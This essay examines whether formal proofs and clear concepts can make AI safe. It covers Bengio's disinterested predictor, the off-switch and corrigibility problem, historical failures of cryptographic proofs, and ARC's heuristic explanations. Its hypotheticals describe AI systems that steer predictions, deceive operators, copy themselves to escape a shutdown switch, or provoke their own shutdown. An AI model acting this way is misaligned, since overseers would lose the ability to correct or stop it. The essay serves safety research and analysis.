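Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since worked on an AI that would predict the world without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of this predictor, *Q*, which answers a question with a probability.

Training pushes *Q* towards the Bayesian posterior, which the paper calls *P*ₙ. This posterior starts with a probability for every account of how the world works that someone could write as a program, with shorter accounts getting more, and updates those probabilities on a fixed collection of data using the ordinary rules of probability. Nobody could calculate *P*ₙ exactly, so *Q* approximates it. Bengio and colleagues count a prediction as honest if it depends on the starting probabilities, the data and the kinds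 of model considered, and not on the effects the answer will have, so an honest prediction can still be wrong.

An AI trained on ordinary text may learn to imitate the people who wrote it, including their ambitions and their lies. To avoid this, developers would label most of the data as statements somebody made. For example, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. *Q* would then have to explain why somebody might say so, and whether the claim is true would be a separate question. Bengio and colleagues describe what this labelling must achieve but don't supply a finished method.

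Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses *Q* to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a harm that people have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The paper's most interesting concept defines what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the outcome. Some swaps of possible futures, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss, leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if its answer to any question stays the same when such a swap changes the futures the question is about.

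Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one place left or right along a line at each step. The published forecast influences the move, so any forecast between 25 and 75 percent makes itself accurate. If the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of a move to the right, the chance becomes 70 percent. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +10 could therefore steer it there using only accurate forecasts. It would forecast a probable move to the right whenever the marker was left of +10, and a probable move to the left whenever the marker was to the right of it.

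Left and right are otherwise interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat −5 as the mirror image of +5. The steering predictor doesn't, because it pushes the marker to the right from both places. The definition therefore detects a hidden aim that no accuracy check would reveal. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a predictor that steers the marker towards 0 still passes, because 0 is its own mirror image.

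They prove that the ideal posterior *P*ₙ is consequence-invariant. A partly trained *Q* almost certainly isn't, since its mistakes will be lopsided, so they apply the requirement to the training process, which must never favour one predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. They concede that the formal version of this requirement would be hard to test from a system's behaviour.

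### A short theorem

The safety theorem starts with a harmful event *H* that people choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) These probabilities come from the ideal posterior *P*ₙ, not from the real world.

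Now sort all the possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each is from *P*ₙ. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks have random settings. Let *C* be a number such that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by more than *C*. According to the theorem, at every step of training,

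probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the chance that a predictor is dangerous is at most *C* × *R*. The overall chance is a weighted average of these chances, so it can't be higher than *C* × *R* either. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band and training multiplies that fraction by no more than a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

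Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is just algebra once the reader grants the condition on *C*. The formal condition requires *C* to be finite, but it doesn't require *C* to be small. If *C* were a billion in the example, the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1, which is true of every probability. So the case for safety depends on informal reasons for thinking that *C* and *R* are small.

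Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so these could become more common only by accident. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could cause a mental-health disaster only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the 10,000 errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call these figures illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

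But that number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred held that belief, *R* could be close to one in a hundred. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a related weakness, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors that matter barely affect the training loss.

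Researchers could try to show that *R* is large by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice.

By design, the theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of an honest predictor, interactions among several predictors, or an agent that somebody builds around one. Because *P*ₙ determines which predictors are dangerous, a hazard that the data don't reveal could go uncounted. Even a perfect copy of *P*ₙ might do harm through many releases that are each acceptable alone, so Bengio and colleagues must also assume that its guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment. *Q* might also have internal knowledge that its outputs can't express, a problem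 they say they have only partly reduced. People still have to choose *H*, and according to the paper, a definition of harm that a powerful system couldn't exploit would arguably solve alignment by itself.

The paper makes it easy to separate concept from proof. It uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from stated definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for the rest. It calls its main arguments "semi-formal". LawZero, the nonprofit behind the research, is bolder in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the framework as "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI".

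Even someone who rejects the safety argument can use the definition of consequence-invariance, because it is exact enough to test with examples like the marker on the line. A proof checker could confirm the theorem almost at once, but that would not show that dangerous predictors are rare. Someone would still have to find a limit on *R* for a particular harm, which Bengio and colleagues list as future work.

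## Would a proof be enough without clear concepts?

Suppose engineers want an AI that people can always switch off. They give its computer a switch register, a storage cell that normally holds a 0. Pressing the off-button changes the 0 to a 1. The processor checks the register before every instruction and stops for good if it finds a 1. The engineers worry that the program might change the 1 back to a 0 before the processor checks, so they write a specification requiring that the program never write to the switch register.

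This is a sensible thing to prove. The proof has to show that no address the program ever writes to is the register's address, which resembles the proofs about memory errors in the 123 open-source libraries. Suppose the engineers get a machine-checked proof with no mistakes in it, and the chip behaves exactly as their model describes. The program could still make the switch useless:

- It copies itself to a rented server that has no switch register.
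- It starts another program, which the theorem doesn't cover, and that program writes to the register.
- It sends the operators reassuring reports, so nobody presses the button.
- It pays somebody to cut the wire between the button and the register.

The engineers could add a clause against each of these tricks. But a ban on copying requires a definition of a copy, and it is unclear whether a new program with the same aims would count. A ban on influencing the operators would also stop the program from answering their questions. And the engineers can only add clauses for tricks they have thought of.

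The specification also rules out some repairs that people may want. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask for an AI that tends to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least tells its programmers. If the switch register jammed, repairing it might involve writing to it, which the specification forbids.

The specification gap is the difference between a specification and what people wanted. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, says that people want an AI with an off-switch to want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself, not to want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and not to want to cause anyone to press it. All three conditions are about what the AI wants, whereas the engineers' theorem is about a memory address. Armstrong (2010), in an earlier paper also called *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with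 a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. To avoid being destroyed, the AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

### Trying to write the wish down

Soares and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Armstrong, tried to express the wish in mathematics. In their model, an agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. One scoring rule, *U*_N, rewards its normal work. Another, *U*_S, rewards shutting down. The programmers don't fully trust *U*_N, which is why they want a button. They need to combine the two rules into one that meets five demands:

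1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises *U*_N.

The simplest proposal is to use *U*_S if someone presses the button and *U*_N if nobody does. An agent with this rule shuts down when told to. Whether it tries to influence the programmers depends on how many points it gets for shutting down.

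Suppose an agent earns 10 points for normal work, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press its shutdown button. By giving up 1 point from its work, the agent can deceive them and cut that chance to 10 percent. If shutting down earns 2 points, honesty earns 6 on average and deception earns 8.3, so the agent deceives them. If shutting down earns 20 points, honesty earns 15 on average, but giving up 1 point from its work to raise the chance of a press to 90 percent earns 18.9, so the agent might do something alarming on purpose to get the button pressed. Setting the shutdown reward at 10, the value of the work the agent would lose, removes both incentives. But that value changes. If the agent won a lottery, its work could be worth far more than 10 points, and it would again have a reason to prevent a press.

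Soares and colleagues then studied a version of Armstrong's utility indifference, in which the reward adjusts itself. After a press, the agent gets its *U*_S score plus a correction, which for each possible first action is

(expected *U*_N if nobody presses) − (expected *U*_S if somebody does).

The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it shuts down after a press, and that it won't accept even the smallest loss of *U*_N to change the chance of a press. They also found two serious failures, although the behavior they proved sounds like what people wanted.

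In one, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches the toss. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction guarantees the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, although it was supposed to have no incentive to cause a press. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

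The theorem about changing the chance of a press is still correct. It measures a loss by the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and by that measure the arm is a gain. A proof checker would accept the theorem without warning about the arm. Soares and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the formula with their informal idea of manipulation.

The other failure concerns machines that the agent controls. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the off-button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, even if *U*_S heavily penalises machines that keep running afterwards, because the correction cancels the penalty. Armstrong's own version avoids this, but it makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

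Soares and colleagues also rejected two less formal ideas. Penalising deception leaves the agent with a reason to mislead people, so it searches for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

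Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

Later work has not settled what the specification should be. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that one agent design meets six such demands, but only if three stated conditions hold, some physical precautions are taken, and the world lets the agent avoid a penalty built into its design. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the demand that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent might be right to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. If so, even a perfect proof that an agent meets this demand would establish a property that people shouldn't always want.

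### What happened to "provable security"

Cryptographers have published security proofs since the 1970s, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses their record as a warning about AI. Koblitz and Menezes (2004) describe the early cases in detail in *Another Look at “Provable Security”*.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme and proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message and sends the remainder after division by *n*. The owner of the primes decrypts the message by finding the square roots of that remainder and picking the one that makes sense.

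Rabin's proof shows how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into a program that factors *n*. With *n* = 77, somebody who doesn't know the two primes could do the following:

1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give 23 to the code-breaking program. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program can't tell which one its user picked, so half the time it returns 32 or 45.
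3. Subtract. If the program returns 32, the difference from 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7.
4. If it returns 10 or 67, start again with another number.

Ron Rivest soon noticed that the owner of the primes can also find these square roots. An attacker who tricks the owner into decrypting a few chosen numbers can therefore follow the steps in Rabin's proof to factor *n*. Ten decryptions are enough more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the attacker can then read every later message. An attacker could plausibly get these decryptions by posing as a customer who had lost some data in a crash. Rabin's proof was correct, but it was a mistake to assume that an attacker would only intercept messages.

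Daniel Bleichenbacher found a subtler attack in 1998. A widely used protocol based on RSA encryption, which standards bodies had approved, required each decrypted message to have a certain format. If it didn't, the receiving computer sent back an error message. Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could send many altered versions of an intercepted message, record which ones caused errors, and work out the original. A proof based on a better concept of security would have helped. Cryptographers already had a stricter definition that let the attacker request decryptions, and Koblitz and Menezes point out that a protocol proved secure under it would have resisted the attack.

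Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) presented a way for several people to sign different messages with one short signature. The scheme's security depended on a new mathematical problem being hard. To support that assumption, the paper included a proof that any attack using only the basic operations of the underlying algebra would take an enormous number of steps.

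About a year later, Hwang, Lee and Yung solved the problem with two queries and simple algebra. The attacker may ask for sample solutions and has to produce a new one. Every solution contains the same secret quantity exactly once. If the attacker combines two samples in proportions that add up to 1, the result also contains the secret exactly once. A second condition on the proportions makes the result fit the new case, so the attacker only has to solve two equations in two unknowns. In *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, Koblitz and Menezes (2010) call the published theorem "dramatically false". Its four-page proof effectively assumed that attackers would make queries and wait for a coincidence, so it didn't cover attackers who solve equations.

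Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme, and a later version of their paper offers a corrected scheme, a new assumption and a revised proof. They could do this because the people who can repair a signature scheme survive its failure.

### Three faults

These cases involve three faults that need different remedies.

- **Wrong specification.** The switch-register theorem and Rabin's theorem are both true, but neither covers everything people needed.
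- **Wrong system model.** The specification may be right but the real machine may not behave like its mathematical description. For example, a proof that a program can't change a memory cell may hold for an ideal circuit, but If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the "rowhammer" attack, which changes a cell in a real chip by rapidly rewriting its neighbours.
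- **Wrong proof.** Somebody makes a mistake in the reasoning, as Boldyreva and colleagues did.

Machine checking rules out only invalid proofs. A sound checker would have rejected the four-page argument, but it would have correctly accepted Rabin's proof.

AI can now write very long proofs, so wrong proofs are becoming the easiest of these faults to avoid. Specifications haven't improved as quickly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal statements usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. Proving that an agent obeys a mistranslated statement may give false reassurance.

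Users can also misjudge how much of a system a proof covers. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification had missed in two cryptographic libraries. Nine of them, including a bug that caused real decryption failures in Signal, were in code that nobody had verified.

### Safe DNA and other physical properties

The gap between what a proof establishes and what is true of the world is widest when the property is physical. Tegmark and Omohundro's example was a DNA synthesis machine that won't start until it receives a proof that its product is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, speaking in a personal capacity in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nobody knows what all the DNA in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond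 what is possible today.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but objects to exaggerated claims about it. He thinks the world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

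*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of formal rules for proofs. Even with such rules, it would be hard for software to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

A much narrower property might be provable. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, and engineers could prove that its software always checks orders against the list correctly. But this wouldn't stop a capable AI from designing a pathogen that isn't on the list. To rule that out, someone would need a definition of "dangerous to humans" that applies to molecules nobody has made.

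### Does mathematics rule out proving safety?

Some researchers argue that the whole project is impossible in principle. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves several impossibility results in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

Suppose a programming language can express every possible computation, with no limit on time or memory. A program counts as safe here if it never performs one particular forbidden operation when run on the input 0. A rulebook counts as checkable if every program it approves, and no other, has a finite certificate that a computer can check in finite time. No checkable rulebook approves all the safe programs and no unsafe ones.

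To see why, take any program *Q* and write a new program that simulates *Q* internally, then performs the forbidden operation if *Q* stops. The new program is safe exactly when *Q* runs forever, so a perfect rulebook would provide a certificate for every such *Q*. A computer could then run *Q* while searching for a certificate, and it would always find out whether *Q* stops. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program.

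Confirming that a program is *unsafe* does not raise this difficulty, because anyone can run it until it performs the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook will fail to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook approves only safe programs, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation.

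The usual reply is that such theorems are about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose particular ones. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, made this reply in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which addressed an earlier paper with the same basic argument. CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can write programs that are easy to verify, and an AI doesn't have to run arbitrary code. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

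Pérez-Acle's own results support much of this reply. Of 2.2 million random programs, only about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status the experiment could determine. Most of the hard cases are programs written to defeat the test. A hostile AI might write such programs, but a gatekeeper can refuse any program without a proof of safety, as in proof-carrying code. The gatekeeper will then reject some safe programs, but it never has to run an unsafe one.

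Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle settle every case. But on some programs, any checker that is always right would take about as many steps as the time limit for running them. That could be roughly 2^*m* steps for a program that uses *m* bits of memory.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies similar reasoning to AI that modifies itself. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Here too, developers could reject any change without a proof, but they would also reject some good ones.

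These theorems are therefore a fairly weak reason to distrust a proof that somebody has. They also assume that people have already named the forbidden operation, though naming it was the hard part with the off-switch. Pérez-Acle says the forbidden operation is not a model of harm.

### The case for narrow proofs

Defenders of formal verification can accept nearly all of this. Their best answer is that some properties are narrow enough to state exactly, and that people can audit specifications. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends formal verification for AI-written code, the software around an AI, and containment measures. It says verification gives a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but that present methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

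The register theorem is useful on this view because it rules out one way of defeating the switch, and a failed attempt to prove it might reveal a bug. Engineers could prove similar theorems about the network connection and the code that starts other programs. Pérez-Acle suggests stating requirements as observable actions, such as publishing a signed record before acting, because a finite log is then enough to confirm that the program complied.

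Auditing works too, at least sometimes. Rivest found the weakness in Rabin's scheme by thinking about it. An audit also takes far less work than checking a proof by hand. In DeepMind's Signal project, the text people had to read was a tiny fraction of the length of the proofs.

But auditors have to compare a specification with what people want, so they need to understand that clearly enough. Soares and colleagues could recognise the coin-pressing arm as a failure because they had some idea of what manipulation was, but they could not write a specification that ruled out manipulation and met their other demands. Proving many narrow properties doesn't necessarily replace such a specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of AI agents handling transactions, where blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

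A proof without clear concepts isn't enough for a first critical try. Engineers should still prove that the program doesn't change the switch register, because that rules out one way to fail. But if the AI has copied itself to another machine before somebody presses the button, pressing it won't stop the AI even though the proof is correct, and the engineers won't get a chance to write a better specification.

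## Would clear concepts be enough without a proof?

Suppose researchers have finished deconfusion. They know what a goal is and what it means for an AI to accept being switched off, and they can explain why their design accepts it. They build the AI, and it improves itself by making 10,000 changes to its own program. Because they understand the design well, each change has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of spoiling the design.

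If these failures are independent, the chance that none occurs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for surviving many critical tries. With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 37 percent. So the researchers will probably fail, even though they can be 99.99 percent sure of each change. To reduce the overall risk to 1 percent, they would need *p* to be about one in a million.

Testing could hardly show that *p* was so low. If a change passes *m* tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*m*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests of every change without a failure, and any failure might be the catastrophe the researchers want to prevent. Yudkowsky was thinking of this build-up of small risks when he saw a possible role for something like proof in self-modification.

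A valid proof does not become less reliable as it gets longer. People who check a long proof by hand get tired and miss things, but a proof checker applies the same rules to the last step as to the first. One proof can also cover every change at once, as the invariant did for the water tank. The researchers would prove that the first version of the AI has some property, and that any version with the property makes only changes that preserve it. The property would then survive 10,000 changes or 10 billion. (The Löbian obstacle makes the second part hard to prove if each version relies on its successor's proofs.)

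### Errors that every step shares

A proof removes only some of the risk. Let *q* be the chance that something every step relies on, such as the specification, is wrong, and suppose that such an error is fatal. Without a proof, the chance of survival is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*. With one, it is 1 − *q*. If *q* is 5 percent, the proof raises the chance of survival from 35 percent to 95 percent. If *q* is 70 percent, the proof raises it from 11 percent to only 30 percent.

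The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and good understanding makes them less so. Engineers who know why a bridge can carry a lorry don't face a separate risk each time one crosses, because if they are right about one lorry, they are right about every lorry of that weight. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 changes succeed or all of them fail, so the chance of any failure stays at one in 10,000.

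The argument from compounding is strong when the errors are slips, such as a typing mistake, a mix-up of units, or a rule applied to a case it doesn't fit, but much weaker when the only likely error is in an idea that every step uses. Any real project has both kinds of error, and nobody knows the proportions for an AI that rewrites itself.

### Bombs that worked the first time

Engineers often succeed at the first attempt with good theory and no formal proof. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without having tested the design at full scale. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and the physicists were confident that it would explode. They had tested their more complicated plutonium design three weeks earlier, and it also worked the first time.

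They also faced a question that resembles a first critical try. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Nobody could safely test this. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. They reached the correct conclusion using physical theory and estimates of reaction rates, without a formal proof.

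The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb misjudged how its fuel would behave. The fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium and releases energy and another fast neutron. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing because they thought it would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which typically takes most of a second to decay, far longer than the explosion lasts.

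The bomb's designers had left out another reaction, in which a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron. The lithium-7 they had treated as inert therefore supplied extra tritium, which fueled more fusion. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the bomb's casing, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6.

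The designers' model contained a false statement about the world, that lithium-7 was inert. Their concepts were mostly clear, since they knew what a nuclear reaction was and how to work out a yield from a list of reactions. Better checking of their reasoning wouldn't have helped either, because a proof checker would have accepted a correct calculation from the false model. A laboratory could have exposed the error safely by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 and measuring the tritium.

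A formal proof might have helped indirectly, because someone would have had to write down the assumption that lithium-7 produces no tritium, and a colleague might then have asked how anyone knew. A cautious model, of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, would have helped more. If the designers had allowed for all the lithium behaving like lithium-6, the crudest scaling would have given an upper estimate of 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 megatons. The estimate matches the actual yield exactly only by luck, since much of the energy came from uranium, but planners who took it seriously would have kept people further away.

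### Does extrapolation need theorems?

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy argued about a similar case in a forum exchange. Shah didn't object to theory in general, but he doubted theoretical *guarantees* of AI safety. He imagined a designer who proves that a bridge will stand as long as the forces on it stay below some limit. The bridge then collapses from resonance, in which small pushes in time with its natural swing build up.

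Kosoy replied that a proof covering all forces below the limit would also cover resonance, even if the designer had never heard of it, because resonance follows from the equations of motion. She is right about the physics. Suppose a steady push bends the bridge by 1 centimetre. In the simplest equation for a swinging object, a push of the same strength that repeats in time with the swing moves the bridge by 1/(2*ζ*) centimetres, where *ζ* measures how quickly the swinging dies away. If *ζ* is 0.01, the bridge moves 50 centimetres. A designer would find this by solving the full equation, but not by considering only steady pushes.

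Shah thought that in complicated environments people would either fail to prove anything or rely on assumptions that don't hold. Castle Bravo is better evidence for his view than the bridge is. Resonance follows from the equations for a swinging object, but the reaction that the bomb's designers left out didn't follow from the ones they had listed.

They also disagreed about how people extrapolate from tests. Kosoy said the losses from trial and error would be too great for a mission to Mars or a superintelligent AI, so developers need theory to know what they can safely conclude from experiments on weaker systems. Shah answered that he copes well with new programming problems and usually doesn't prove his code correct. Kosoy said she could turn her own informal reasoning about code into a proof, and that mathematicians mostly work this way. She also uses methods already proved correct, such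 as those for solving systems of equations. When a method's assumptions hold only roughly, she can calculate how much the difference matters.

She did admit to having made a sandwich that morning without a mathematical theory. Shah asked why she trusted that sort of extrapolation, from familiar ingredients to a slightly new arrangement, but not the sort found in informal arguments about AI. He saw no difference in kind. The circumstances, at least, are different. A person making a sandwich has made hundreds like it, and little is lost if it turns out badly. Developers facing a first critical try have no close precedents and must not fail, so they need better grounds for extrapolating, though not necessarily theorems.

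Shah's other argument was about time. Suppose somebody has to say whether 21 coin tosses gave more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1 percent chance of misreporting each toss. Another is perfect, but its builders have only an even chance of finishing it in time. The first machine is the better plan because it gives the right answer about 97 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the second if its builders guess when they don't finish.

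The first machine does so well because one misreported toss rarely changes which side has the majority. If it had to report every toss correctly, it would succeed only 81 percent of the time with 21 tosses, and from 69 tosses onwards the perfect machine would be more likely to succeed. Shah offered the example only to show why someone might prefer an easier, riskier option. An AI that changes itself might survive a few bad changes, as in the majority vote, or a single one might ruin it, as in the stricter task.

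Shah and Kosoy were closer by the end than these examples suggest. Shah said he would change his mind considerably if he saw a mathematical definition that really captured safety. Kosoy accepted that, under time pressure, people might do better with a mixture of unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning. She wanted them to prepare this as a fallback while they kept working towards realistic models.

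### Proof as a sign of understanding

In a related forum debate, one participant argued that humanity is doomed without proofs, because their absence would show that people didn't understand the system well enough to predict whether it was safe. The participant thought the proofs themselves would contribute little to safety directly.

The participant's example was a program that sorts a list. You can check that a list is in order by comparing each item only with the next. Someone who understands this can design the program and has also done most of the work of proving it correct. On this view, once researchers know what "aligned" means, a team of experts could produce a proof within a year or two.

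The other participant doubted that words such as "deception" have exact definitions. People can recognise clear cases of deception, which is enough for testing, but a proof has to settle every case. Someone who reads a conversation between Alice and Bob may be able to tell whether Bob manipulated her without being able to prove that he will never manipulate anybody. If that's right, people could understand deception quite well without having a proof, so the lack of one would be weak evidence of confusion.

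The first participant also had a good answer to arguments from the success of ordinary engineering. Engineers start from an understanding of what they are building and use tests mainly to catch mistakes and phenomena they have missed. They also leave a safety margin, often by making a beam about twice as strong as it needs to be. Nobody can build such a margin into an AI, because nobody knows which quantity to increase.

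In a forum post, a writer called Cinera makes the broader case for theorems. Cinera wants arguments for safety that still hold when an AI becomes more capable, when it meets conditions unlike its training, and when it builds successors. Theorems can hold in all three cases if their assumptions are true of the real world, and Cinera thinks less rigorous arguments may hold in none of them. Cinera accepts that theorems matter less if AI improves slowly enough for developers to learn from each generation.

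In the comments on *A brief case for theorems*, one reader could not think of any field of security where proving theorems was very helpful, and gave crash tests, burglar-proofing and nuclear launch codes as examples of fields where it wasn't. Others offered cryptography, planes and trains as counterexamples. Another reader imagined a team with a flawless, machine-checked proof that training will produce a safe AI. The proof assumes that training is a smooth process, but real training moves in small jumps. At a delicate point, one jump sends the AI the wrong way, and the AI kills everyone. Cinera replied that this would be a badly chosen theorem, and that researchers should test their assumptions by experiment at every stage.

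### Between a hunch and a proof

One reader of the post would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true, even without a proof of the conjecture. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A rough calculation shows that the reader's confidence is reasonable.

There are 500,000 ways to split a million into two whole numbers. About one number in 14 of that size is prime. If primes were scattered at random, both numbers would be prime in about one pair in 191, or roughly 2,600 pairs. But a million is even, so the numbers in each pair are both odd or both even, and every prime except 2 is odd. This doubles the estimate to about 5,200. The true number is 5,402. Other regularities would change the estimate slightly, but the conjecture requires only one pair, and the estimate keeps growing for larger numbers.

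The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to reason about neural networks in this way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a "heuristic explanation", in which the parts of a system are presumed unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation is always open to revision in light of later discoveries.

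ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between their parts, including accidental ones. Other researchers trained a small network on a simple task and proved several lower limits on its accuracy. Checking every input gave the best limit but the longest proof, and the shorter proofs gave weaker limits. ARC's heuristic estimate for the same network was much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved limits were.

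ARC measures the quality of an explanation by how much surprise it leaves. In its example, a circuit of logic gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which counts as 256 bits of surprise. The last gate outputs TRUE if either of its two inputs is TRUE, which happens three-quarters of the time with random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. A fuller explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. Stating that takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. This explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general.

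The method could be most useful for rare catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all met. Each has a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Researchers would need about 10^18 random trials to measure this directly, but only about three million to estimate the three conditions separately. As with Bengio and colleagues' chatbot, the estimate depends on independence. If a single hidden cause produced all three conditions, the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

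### What ARC can estimate so far

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) is ARC's most developed result on neural networks. It gives a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of network in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds up the results and passes each total through a fixed function.

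The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. Reducing the typical error to *ε* takes about 1/*ε*² runs. If each layer has *n* units and the number of layers is fixed, a run takes about *n*² operations, so the total is about *n*²/*ε*². Wu and colleagues start instead from the known distribution of the inputs. They work out, one layer at a time, the approximate averages of the values inside the network, how those values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve.

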